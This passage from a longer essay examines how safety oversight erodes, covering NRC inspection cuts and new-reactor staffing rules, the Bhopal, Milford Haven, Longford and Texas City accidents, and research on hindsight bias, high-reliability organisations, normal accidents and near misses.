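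The case for the changes is that plants have improved since 2000 and some inspections take many hours but find very little. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of the 95 reactors in the top performance category for 2025. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* praises the staff for basing their proposals on past findings and removing duplicated work. Davis-Besse partly supports this view, since the inspector there knew about the acid but did not recognise its importance. The commissioners have ordered refresher training for inspectors, which addresses that problem more directly than extra inspection hours would.

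Power Technology reported that the staff's earlier proposals, from 2025, had drawn criticism. Another objection is that the NRC gave Davis-Besse less attention because it wrongly considered it a good plant. In February 2001, while the reactor lid was corroding, inspectors examined how the plant dealt with its problems and found nothing significant. An inspection that finds nothing may be unnecessary, but it may also be too superficial, or it may keep a company careful because its staff expect to be inspected.

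The industry's accident record cannot settle this. American reactors have run for roughly 2,400 reactor-years since 2000 without a meltdown. By the same calculation as for the shuttle, the true rate could be as high as one meltdown per 800 reactor-years, and there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing none over that period. With 95 reactors, that rate would mean a meltdown about every eight years. The real risk is probably much lower, but the evidence for that comes from engineering analysis and the condition of the plants, which inspectors help to check.

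The commissioners built in some protection. They kept a regular team inspection of how plants solve their own problems. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of slides by Obadina and Siwy, compares this with holding one only in response to trouble. Staff must assess the combined effect of the changes, with completion planned for December 2028, and can restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly. However, they will have fewer inspections and fewer recorded minor problems to help them detect a decline.

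In January, the NRC also decided to stop counting problems rated "white", the second-lowest of four levels, towards a plant's overall rating if the company found them itself (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Inspectors still follow up these problems. The new rule may encourage companies to look harder for faults, but ratings could also improve without any change at the plants.

The NRC mentions advances in technology among its reasons for reducing oversight, but the main reasons are the industry's record and political direction. Oversight is therefore shrinking without much new automation at the plants. It is too early to tell whether safety will suffer.

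### Operators for new reactors

New reactor designs combine more automation with fewer people. Under the NRC's traditional rules, a plant with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift. Designers of small reactors argue that this requirement makes little sense for a reactor that has much less fuel and that gravity and natural circulation can cool without pumps. Staffing each small unit like a large one could also make it too expensive to run.

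In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved NuScale's plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room, after the company had tested crews in a simulator. The plan also dropped the shift technical adviser, an engineer the NRC had required after Three Mile Island to help operators diagnose accidents.

A broader set of rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, goes further. In its 2024 draft, the NRC proposed letting companies justify their own staffing levels instead of following a fixed table. For reactors that could keep the public safe without human action, it proposed a new class of operator whom the company would train and qualify, without an individual NRC licensing exam. These operators would not necessarily have to be at the reactor, but they would need to receive its data and be able to shut it down. The draft therefore allowed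 remote and highly automated operation while keeping a person responsible. The NRC finalised Part 53 in March 2026, and officials expect it to speed up and simplify licensing, according to Nuclear News.

Three Mile Island gives designers a good argument for limiting operators' control over safety systems. If the operators there had been unable to cut back the emergency cooling, their misunderstanding of the reactor's condition would have done much less harm. A reactor that cools itself for days also gives people time to get help, which the crew of Air France Flight 447 did not have.

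That argument depends on the reactor behaving as its designers predict. The isolation condenser at Fukushima needed no pumps either, but its valves had to be open, and operators had to know whether they were. One person watching several reactors that almost never need attention would have even less practice than the operators Bainbridge described. Simulator tests can show how a crew handles the failures that designers have thought of, but new designs have little operating history to reveal other failures.

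Independent review of these questions may also narrow. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, will now limit its licensing reviews to truly novel and noteworthy issues, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*. The first remotely operated reactor should easily qualify for review, but the tenth may not, even if the first nine have run for only a few years.

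## Accident investigations in chemical processing

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, most of the safeguards at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, were missing or too weak. One tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that boils at 39 °C and reacts violently with water. Water got into the tank, the liquid heated and boiled, and the gas spread over the crowded districts nearby. Estimates of the death toll range from about 3,800 to more than 15,000.

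| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0 °C, so that any reaction would start slowly | Off since June |
| Temperature alarm | Warn staff of a reaction | Useless, because the uncooled tank was already warmer than the alarm's setting |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby, and too small for a release of this size |
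| Flare | Burn escaping gas | Out of use, because staff had removed a corroded length of pipe |
| Water jets | Bring down gas that got past the other defences | Unable to reach the top of the stack, where the gas came out |

The Bhopal plant was losing money because Indian farmers were buying less of its pesticide than the company had expected. Managers had roughly halved the crew on each shift in the methyl isocyanate unit and cut back maintenance. Shortly before the disaster, they had also eliminated the night shift's maintenance supervisor position.

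Investigators still disagree about how the water got in. Consultants working for Union Carbide argued that a disgruntled worker had connected a hose to the tank. Others thought water had leaked in from pipes that staff were washing that evening, because nobody had inserted a metal plate to seal off the line. Inserting the plate would normally have involved the maintenance supervisor. The dispute matters for deciding who was to blame, but much less for understanding drift, because even a saboteur would probably have done less harm if the tank had been cold.

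Automation played almost no part in the loss of oversight at Bhopal. Former employees told the *New York Times* that the plant lacked the computerised monitoring used at its sister plant in West Virginia. Managers removed people who did the checking and did not replace them with automated systems.

### Milford Haven

In 1994, operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, could not tell what was happening in the plant despite having a computerised control system. On the morning of Sunday 24 July, a lightning storm disrupted operations. A valve at the bottom of a distillation tower closed, but the control system showed it as open. For several hours, pumps fed liquid into the tower while none could leave. The liquid eventually reached the flare system, where a pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Nobody died, partly because few people were at work on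 a Sunday.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they shared the alarms equally, each operator had less than five seconds to read, acknowledge and act on each one. Computerised control makes such alarm floods more likely because adding an alarm costs almost nothing. On an older panel, each alarm needed its own lamp and wiring, so engineers had a reason to leave out the unimportant ones.

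The operators had been struggling for more than four hours before the final flood, so the design of the screens better explains why nobody found the closed valve earlier. Each screen showed one part of the plant, and none gave an overview or compared the liquid going into the tower with the liquid coming out. The operators had not learned to make that comparison themselves.

The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, also lists poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Automation weakened oversight here because the system gave operators hundreds of details but no overview of the process. The operators were paying attention, so complacency had little to do with it. The regulator's remedy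 included more automation, with a device to stop the feed before the tower overfilled.

### Longford

Operators at Esso's gas plant at Longford, in Victoria, Australia, dealt with hundreds of alarms a day and often kept equipment running for long periods with an alarm active. Most of the time nothing went wrong, so they stopped treating an active alarm as something they had to act on.

On the night before the accident, liquid in one of the plant's towers rose past its alarm level and spilled into a system that circulated warm oil. The oil pumps stopped the next morning, 25 September 1998. Without warm oil, a heat exchanger cooled to about −48 °C, cold enough to make its steel brittle. Operators who did not know of this danger later restarted the flow, and the exchanger cracked open. The explosion and fire killed two workers and injured eight, and most of Victoria went without gas for about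 two weeks.

In 1992, Esso had moved its engineers from Longford to Melbourne, about 200 kilometres away. The royal commission that investigated the accident thought both groups lost knowledge as a result, because operators no longer learned from daily contact with engineers, and engineers no longer saw how people actually ran the plant. If an alarm was always on, operators came to consider it normal and had no reason to call Melbourne about it, but an engineer on site might have noticed it and asked.

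The engineers' move away from the plant is a plausible but unproven cause of the accident, since the plant ran for six years afterwards. The commission also criticised Esso for never carrying out a planned study of the hazards in that part of the plant, which could have identified the danger from cold. The engineers left because of a company reorganisation, so automation did not cause the loss of oversight, but it may have made the move look safer, because a plant that records its own data seems easy to supervise from a distance. Anyone who had checked the records could have seen that the tower was running in alarm.

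### Texas City: the overfilled tower

People also failed to look at the records at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston. An explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Investigators conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The CSB is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot write rules or impose fines.

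The accident happened as staff restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. Liquid enters such a tower near the middle, and a furnace heats it. The lighter part rises as vapour, and the heavier part drains from the bottom. The tower was 170 feet tall, but only the lowest few feet were full of liquid in normal operation, so the level gauge covered only a five-foot band within the bottom nine feet. Under the written procedure, operators were to fill the tower to the middle of that band.

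Operators usually filled the vessel above the level set in the procedure because the level swung during start-ups and they knew that losing the liquid at the bottom could damage the furnace. Nobody had taught them that too much liquid was also dangerous. In 15 of the 19 start-ups over five years, including the last, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge. The control computer had recorded this, but managers did not review the data, and engineers and supervisors said they had not known. This is a clear case of practical drift, and the operators had a sensible reason for each step.

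During the night, an operator filled the tower until the gauge read 99 per cent. One high-level alarm sounded, as it normally did, but a second, independent alarm failed. The operator left an hour before the end of his shift, and the logbook gave his successors a single vague line about what he had done. In the morning, a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full led the day operator to close the valve at the bottom of the tower. Feed began to flow in again at 9.51. The investigators later calculated how far the gauge was from the truth:

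| Time | Level shown by the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 8.95 feet | 13.3 feet |
| 11.16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11.50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12.42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1.04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The gauge sensed how strongly the liquid buoyed up a cylinder immersed in it. Once liquid covered the cylinder completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density rather than its depth. Liquid becomes less dense as it warms, so the reading fell while the tower filled. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, so the false reading looked right. He also could not send anyone to check the level by eye, because the inspection glass had been too dirty to read for years.

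The operator could have found the error with a simple calculation. Feed was entering the tower at about 20,000 barrels a day, or 2,500 barrels in three hours, roughly two-thirds of the tower's volume. A faulty meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving. Even using that figure, he could have worked out that enough liquid had accumulated to fill about half the tower. But the flows in and out appeared on separate screens, as at Milford Haven, and neither the procedure nor his training explained the calculation.

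At 1.14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe and forced open three relief valves. The valves discharged into a drum with an open stack, a 1950s design that BP's standards called for replacing. Petrol-like liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

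BP's own investigators emphasised that the explosion would not have happened if the operators had followed the procedure. That is probably true, but it explains little, because crews had departed from the procedure in most earlier start-ups, yet managers had certified it as accurate every year.

### Texas City: fewer people and more work

At BP's Texas City refinery, one control-room operator was running three process units at once. Two people had shared two of those units until 1999, when BP's refining chief called for a 25 per cent cut in fixed costs. The refinery came close to achieving that cut. It merged the two control-room jobs into one and later added a newly built third unit to the same job. BP estimated that running all three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift under normal conditions. That left 1.5 hours for a start-up, which needs far more manual control.

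Reviews in 1999 and 2001 recommended a second control-room operator for start-ups. Managers provided one only for certain stages of the work, which did not include restarting this tower. On the day of the accident, the only supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10.47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. The control-room operator was on his 29th consecutive day of 12-hour shifts.

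Computerised control made this staffing cut possible, because one person could run three units from a central room, but it does not seem to have prompted the cut. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced the cut to the cost target, and nothing in its account suggests that new automation had first reduced the work. A second operator would have seen the same false gauge reading and might not have prevented the explosion, but someone with time to spare would have had a better chance of asking where three hours of feed had gone.

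In some respects the refinery had too little automation. The tower had no device to stop the feed when the level got too high. In 2004, managers told BP's refining chief that they would rely on people and procedures wherever possible instead of buying new hardware. They acknowledged that this left less and less room for human error and would require investing in staff. Yet between 1998 and 2004, BP had halved the training budget for its local sites and cut the training department from 28 people to eight.

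Training was the one area where computers clearly replaced people. BP moved much of it from classrooms to computer-based courses, a decision the head of the department said was about cost. The courses tested facts, such as which alarm belonged to which piece of equipment, and did little to prepare operators for unusual conditions. Simulators might have helped, but managers rejected requests for them.

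The operators may never have learned about overfilling, so it is hard to say whether their understanding had eroded. The refinery's staff as a whole had known more. In 1994, another tower in the same unit overfilled while a faulty gauge gave the operators false readings, and gas escaped from the unit's open stack. Investigators wrote a report at the time, and in 1997 the refinery replaced the stack with a similar one. In 2005, neither the training nor the operating limits for the unit's towers mentioned the danger.

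### Texas City: the injury rate

BP's senior managers judged the refinery's safety largely by its injury rate, which was about a third of the industry average. In July 2004, local managers reported their best rate ever to BP's refining chief. But process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, was getting worse. Incidents in which hazardous material escaped from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

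Better ladders, gloves and habits can reduce falls and cuts at a refinery, but they do not stop a tower from overfilling. An executive responsible for safety in BP's refining business told investigators that the company's leaders had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because the injury rate was improving. Bonuses for the refinery's managers and staff also depended partly on personal safety figures. BP raised the site's bonus scores for 2004, although three workers had died there that year.

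After the explosion, the CSB urged BP to commission an outside review of its five US refineries, which James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five sites, though it did not try to establish the causes of the explosion. Izundu, in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, quotes its conclusion that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety. Because the panel reviewed refineries that had not exploded as well as one that had, its findings are less vulnerable to selection bias than those of most accident reports. They also suggest that the same weaknesses can exist for years without a disaster.

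BP's managers had many other warnings. Consultants reported in January 2005 that they had never seen workers elsewhere so afraid of a catastrophe. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. Even so, BP's leaders had recently asked for another 25 per cent cut in capital spending, and the refinery's manager had won back less than half of it.

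Texas City does not fit Turner's idea of a disaster that nobody saw coming. The danger of the tower itself was poorly understood, which resembles drift, but managers knew that the refinery as a whole was dangerous and kept cutting costs, which is closer to knowingly taking a risk. Maintenance spending did rise by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on equipment that had already broken down.

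The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, had made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on employers with high injury rates. In the 20 years before the explosion, it carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. From 1995 until the explosion, its federal inspectors carried out none of their most thorough planned inspections at any US refinery. After the explosion they found 301 wilful violations, and BP paid a $21 million fine.

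Lack of staff was part of the problem. An OSHA official said the agency had only one fully trained and experienced team of three or four people for such inspections. By contrast, Contra Costa County in California had five engineers for 48 hazardous sites and inspected each site every three years.

The lessons spread slowly even within BP. In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another distillation tower during a start-up because a newly installed level gauge had failed. Liquid got into the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces. In 2022, two workers died in a naphtha fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the 20th anniversary of Texas City, highlights the connection investigators made between the Toledo and Texas City accidents.

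### The dispute over US oversight

Bhopal helped persuade Congress to strengthen the law on chemical accidents in 1990. Congress told OSHA to write rules protecting workers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules protecting the public, and it provided for the CSB to investigate accidents independently. The second Trump administration has sought to shrink parts of this system.

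In 2025, President Trump proposed closing the CSB, which costs about $14 million a year, in his budget request for the following fiscal year. The administration argued that the board duplicates work that OSHA and the EPA can do, and that recommendations for new rules should come from the agencies that can write them. Congress had refused the same proposal throughout Trump's first term.

The CSB's investigations may duplicate other agencies' work, since several agencies usually investigate the same explosion, but at Texas City the CSB also examined OSHA's own record, which OSHA had an obvious interest in playing down. A regulator can examine itself honestly, as the NRC's staff did after Davis-Besse, but nothing obliges it to. The CSB has also had some influence despite having no enforcement powers. After Texas City, the American Petroleum Institute, which writes many of the industry's standards,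 agreed to the CSB's request for new guidelines on where to put trailers.

Supporters of the CSB point out that the losses from Texas City alone, more than $1.5 billion, would fund the agency for about a century. Nobody can show how many explosions its reports have prevented, but with losses that large, it would not have to prevent many to justify its budget.

The EPA is also reviewing its rules. In 2024, under President Biden, the agency required some plants to study safer technologies and ordered independent audits after certain accidents. It also strengthened workers' right to stop dangerous work and gave people living nearby more access to information. In March 2025, the EPA announced it would reconsider these changes. Critics of the 2024 rule say it adds cost and paperwork at plants that rarely have accidents, and that published details could help someone plan an attack. Its defenders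 reply that accidents still kill workers and force neighbours from their homes, and that a lack of past accidents is weak evidence that a plant is safe.

The Texas City refinery explosion gives some support to arguments both for and against independent audits. BP's own auditors had identified poor equipment, inadequate training and overdue safety work well before the explosion, so managers did not need another audit to learn of these problems. But the findings stayed inside the company, and OSHA, which chose its inspections largely by injury rates, had no comparable information about the refinery. An independent audit is more likely to change what happens at a plant if the regulator also reads it and has enough trained inspectors to follow up.

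## Studies of organisations at work and the problem of hindsight

The warnings about the Texas City refinery look unmistakable now, partly because readers and accident investigators know that it exploded. The people the investigators write about did not know that it would. Investigators also seldom visit refineries that have not exploded, so they cannot say how many of those had similar warnings.

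### Judging with the outcome in view

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how much knowing an outcome changes people's view of what led to it. His paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003), describes three experiments with students at Israeli universities.

In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff did not tell some students how the event ended. For the others, he added a sentence stating one of the four outcomes as fact. He varied the outcome from group to group, so most of these students read a false one.

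| Outcome of the war | Average estimate by students who did not know the result | Average estimate by students told that this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events, which gave 24 such comparisons. In every one, students thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Their belief also changed which facts they considered important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. An investigator's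 list of missed warnings may depend on the outcome in the same way.

Some of this change is reasonable, since an explosion is evidence that a plant was dangerous. But it is a problem when someone has to judge what a manager could have known beforehand. In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who had not been told. In the third, 94 students guessed how people who had not been told the outcome had answered, and those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

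Other researchers have had mixed results when repeating the work. A register of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the second experiment with 890 people, finding a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only a small effect (0.12) when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failed replication is described so similarly that it may come from the same sample. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain even for short passages about distant wars. Investigators spend years on a single case, which could make the bias weaker or stronger.

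Documents written before an accident offer some protection against hindsight bias. BP's business plan warned of a death at Texas City before the accident there, but investigators picked it out afterwards. Its value as a warning depends on how many other refineries had similar plans and no deaths.

### Studying only the failures

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 200 refineries explode, and investigators find drift at 9 of the 10. If 171 of the other 190 refineries had also drifted, then 5 per cent of the drifting refineries exploded and so did 5 per cent of the rest, so drift made no difference. If only 38 of the 190 had drifted, then about 19 per cent of the drifting refineries exploded, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the others. The ten accident reports would be identical in both cases, so they cannot show on their own whether drift makes explosions more likely.

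Academic writing on the normalisation of deviance does little to fill this gap. Of the 33 papers that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, 14 were about healthcare. By their count, 21 relied on secondary data, and seven of the rest were case studies. The review combines the papers into an untested framework, and one author did the initial coding. The team searched for papers using the name of the phenomenon, which is likely to miss organisations where people noticed a deviation and corrected it.

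A few of the papers examined ordinary work. Anjum Naweed and colleagues observed train drivers and held interviews, group discussions and a simulation exercise, with 28 participants. Drivers had come to interpret signals in ways that let trains move faster. On some journeys they routinely drove under one cautionary signal after another without reaching a clear one, which made it more likely that someone would pass a stop signal. This is good evidence that researchers can see drift without working backwards from a disaster, though such a small study cannot show how common drift is.

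### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed likely to have disasters but did not, instead of the usual cases where disaster had already struck. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by Karl Weick, chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

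One well-known study of organisations at work took place on aircraft carriers. An aircraft landing on a carrier catches a cable with its hook, and four machines below deck, called arresting engines, absorb the force. A separate team sets each engine by hand for the aircraft's weight. If the setting is too high, the hook can tear out, and if it is too low, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings over the radio. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that experienced listeners hardly followed the talk but reacted almost instantly to anything out of place.

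Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt flight operations if he saw danger. His superiors did not punish him if he was wrong, and often congratulated him publicly if he was right. Roberts adds in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, her later account of the project, that decisions followed rank in quiet periods but in an emergency passed to whoever knew most. Managers watched, and intervened only when they saw something about to go wrong.

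Nearly the whole crew changed every forty months or so, and the researchers credited this turnover with making the ships safer. Almost everyone on board was learning a job or teaching one, so training never stopped, and young officers kept questioning routines that longer-serving crew defended. The researchers thought people in a stable, repetitive workplace were more likely to become complacent. If they were right, newcomers can protect against the normalisation of deviance, because they have not yet learned to see the deviations as normal.

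The crews also kept doing some work by hand alongside advanced equipment. Radar operators logged data with grease pencils, and crews set and checked the cable indicators mechanically. They accepted new technology when it clearly improved reliability but resisted technology introduced for its own sake. Working by hand may have helped them keep the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose, although the researchers did not compare them with crews on a more automated ship.

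The carriers' record is much better evidence than the shuttle's 24 flights. In April 1987, USS Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong engine setting. The calculation used for the shuttle rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a loss rate above about one in 83,000 landings. This limit applies only to losses from wrong engine settings. Experienced staff thought six or seven serious setting errors had happened across the fleet in twenty years. When someone caught a wrong setting in time, nobody recorded it, so the Navy could not have told whether such errors were becoming more common.

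The researchers also saw a safety margin shrink. Before each deployment, a carrier goes through a long training period called a workup. The Navy cut one ship's workup by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. The crew succeeded, but Rochlin and his colleagues judged the risks to people and equipment visibly higher. The referees changed their evaluation procedures to compensate. The researchers warned that the Navy was a "can-do" organisation that would not admit to being unready until very late.

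High-reliability research has the opposite selection problem from accident reports. Roberts concedes that most of it still starts with organisations that researchers believe are, or ought to be, reliable. If less reliable organisations also train constantly and cross-check decisions, those practices do not explain the difference in reliability. Roberts illustrates this with an apocryphal story about an American artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. One man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why until a veteran explained that he was holding the horses, which were no longer there. An observer studying only this crew might have mistaken his stance for a reason the crew was accurate.

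Reliability in one unit also did not guarantee it elsewhere. Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran Diablo Canyon, later had a gas pipeline explode in San Bruno, California. The FAA, another of the original examples, placed the helicopter route involved in the Potomac collision. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* describes a gap between the theory and practice in air traffic control, and Vaughan (2023) studied how controllers responded when a staff shortage coincided with automation. Roberts regrets that the abbreviation for "high-reliability organisation" has become a marketing label. Weick warned that people who treat it as a catchword may stop thinking, as if an organisation that had earned the title could move on to other things.

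### Perrow's normal accidents and Sagan's test

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, even under good management, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity allows small failures to combine in ways that operators cannot foresee or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that one part affects the next with no slack in between. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is time to sort things out if a lecture goes wrong, whereas a misunderstanding in a reactor can do serious harm within minutes.

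Perrow's argument casts doubt on two practices that the Berkeley researchers admired. Backups add parts, which creates more ways for failures to interact, and they may encourage people to take more risks. Letting junior staff decide is sensible in a complex system, where only someone close to the problem understands it. But a tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time for separate groups to reach different conclusions. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled therefore needs local decisions and central control at the same time.

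Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that automatic controls can help operators but can also hide a fault or make operators less able to correct a small failure before it grows. One of his examples is a false alarm on 3 June 1980, when a faulty computer chip at the headquarters of North America's air defences caused computers to report a massive Soviet missile attack. Staff took some time to establish that there was no attack and to trace the fault.

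In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear weapons as a case to test Perrow's view against that of the high-reliability researchers. The case should have favoured the high-reliability researchers, because the military had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid accidents, and nobody had ever set off a nuclear weapon by mistake. Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found a history of close calls.

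One of his cases shows how a backup can add danger. In 1968 a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber there to watch an early-warning radar, in case a Soviet strike destroyed the radar before it could send a warning. If the bomber had crashed on the radar and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, just as they would in an attack.

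Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. Backups, discipline and learning from mistakes had not made the weapons safe. Part of the reason was competition for money, which is also Rasmussen's explanation for drift. According to Borrie, the Air Force in the 1970s resisted extra safety devices that scientists at the Sandia laboratory had proposed for warheads, because it wanted to spend its budget on new weapons.

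Sagan's test is better than most in this field because he picked a case that should have been difficult for the theory he ended up supporting. It is still not decisive. In 1961 a B-52 dropped two hydrogen bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One began the detonation process, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safeguard had failed. Unless both sides agree beforehand on how many near misses each theory allows, pessimists can cite the failed safeguards as evidence and optimists can cite the switch.

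The two sides were also closer than Sagan's contrast suggests. The Berkeley researchers wrote in 1987 that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in both experience and theory. They were trying to explain some striking exceptions, and had not promised that these would last. Sagan's most practical conclusion was that the burden of proof should fall on people who believe nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever, and that they should not rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

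### Accidents without decay

Perrow's theory does not require an organisation to get worse, so a well-run plant could have a normal accident in its first year. John Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* describes another kind of accident that can happen without organisational decay, the epistemic accident, which occurs when a belief that engineers held for good reasons turns out to be false.

Such beliefs are unavoidable because engineers cannot test a design in every condition it will meet over decades of use, and must judge which tests are close enough to real life. The designers of the aircraft on Aloha Airlines flight 243 trusted its straps to contain a tear, but had not allowed for many tiny cracks joining up along a row of rivets. Stricter supervision would not have helped if the supervisors had shared this belief.

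Downer expected these accidents to be more common in highly innovative designs. Perrow's accidents come from coincidences that are unlikely to repeat exactly, but Downer expected these to recur until somebody corrected the mistaken belief, because every aircraft of the same design depends on it. Investigators can therefore tell a gap in knowledge from decay by inspecting similar equipment that another company maintains well. If it has the same hidden damage, the belief about the design is probably wrong. After Alaska Airlines flight 261, the comparison with US Airways pointed to maintenance.

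Defenders of the idea of drift can reply that organisations influence what engineers know. NASA did not know how the shuttle's seals would behave in severe cold, but it could have paid for more tests. A gap in knowledge supports Downer's argument if nobody could reasonably have noticed it, but it looks much more like drift if engineers had noticed it and managers repeatedly declined to pay to close it.

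### Is drift a story imposed afterwards?

Fischhoff called the tendency to see a known outcome as inevitable "creeping determinism". He quoted the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians emphasise the forces that won and push the others into the background. The same criticism applies to accounts of drift. Dekker's history of the greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines leaves out the time the airline shortened the interval, which makes the movement towards disaster look smoother than it was.

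The concept is also hard to refute, because a theorist can call a relaxed precaution "drift" whether or not an accident follows. The aircraft carriers make this problem worse, because their crews worked largely by unwritten practices. The researchers called the ship in operation "the only reliable 'manual'". Such practices count as expertise on a ship with a good record, but an investigator might well describe them as practical drift after a collision.

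Much of the evidence for drift does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Alaska Airlines scheduled greasing far less often in 1996 than in 1985, regardless of what later happened to the aircraft. The hindsight criticism is stronger against the conclusion that the change was dangerous and that people should have seen this. Justifying that conclusion requires a way to recognise drift before an accident.

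### Telling drift from adaptation beforehand

An observer would first have to record the safety margin in physical units and the reason for it. For a petrol tank, these could be the number of minutes between the last alarm and an overflow, and the time staff need to close the valves. The observer would then compare every later change with that original figure instead of the previous one.

In ordinary adaptation, people change how they work but keep the same safety margin, or they reduce it after showing by test or analysis that a smaller one is enough, or after adding another safeguard. In drift, the margin would keep shrinking without new technical evidence or a replacement safeguard, and people would justify each reduction by the fact that nothing has gone wrong. Their response to an unfavourable reading helps to distinguish drift from safe adaptation, because people who are drifting revise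 the limit instead of restoring the margin.

The direction of Alaska Airlines' changes to its greasing interval is weaker evidence than it seems. The airline changed the interval five times between 1985 and 1996, and four of the changes lengthened it. If each change had been equally likely to lengthen or shorten the interval, the chance of at least four lengthening it would have been 19 per cent. A larger sample would be more convincing. Suppose an observer picks 40 safety tasks at random, before knowing of any trouble, and finds that managers have relaxed 30 and tightened 10. On the same assumption, the chance of at least 30 relaxations would be about one in 900. Better equipment might still justify many of them, so the observer would have to check the reasons.

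This method cannot detect an error in the original margin, so it would miss many of the accidents Downer describes. It also requires access over several years, because a single reduction is weak evidence of drift. The carrier with the shortened workup would have been a good test case. The cut was a temporary risk if the Navy restored the two weeks before the next deployment, but it was part of a drift if planners treated the shorter workup as the new standard and the referees kept their adjusted procedures.

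## Experiments on repeated success and on supervising machines

Observing drift before an accident takes years of access to an organisation, but experimenters can shorten the wait by making accidents frequent. They have studied whether people take more risk after a gamble turns out well and whether people check a reliable machine less than they should. Both behaviours are steps in the theories of drift.

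### Near misses that look like successes

The shuttle's safe returns reassured NASA's managers. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether other people would react the same way. They asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. Both groups rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and the manager whose mission failed much lower.

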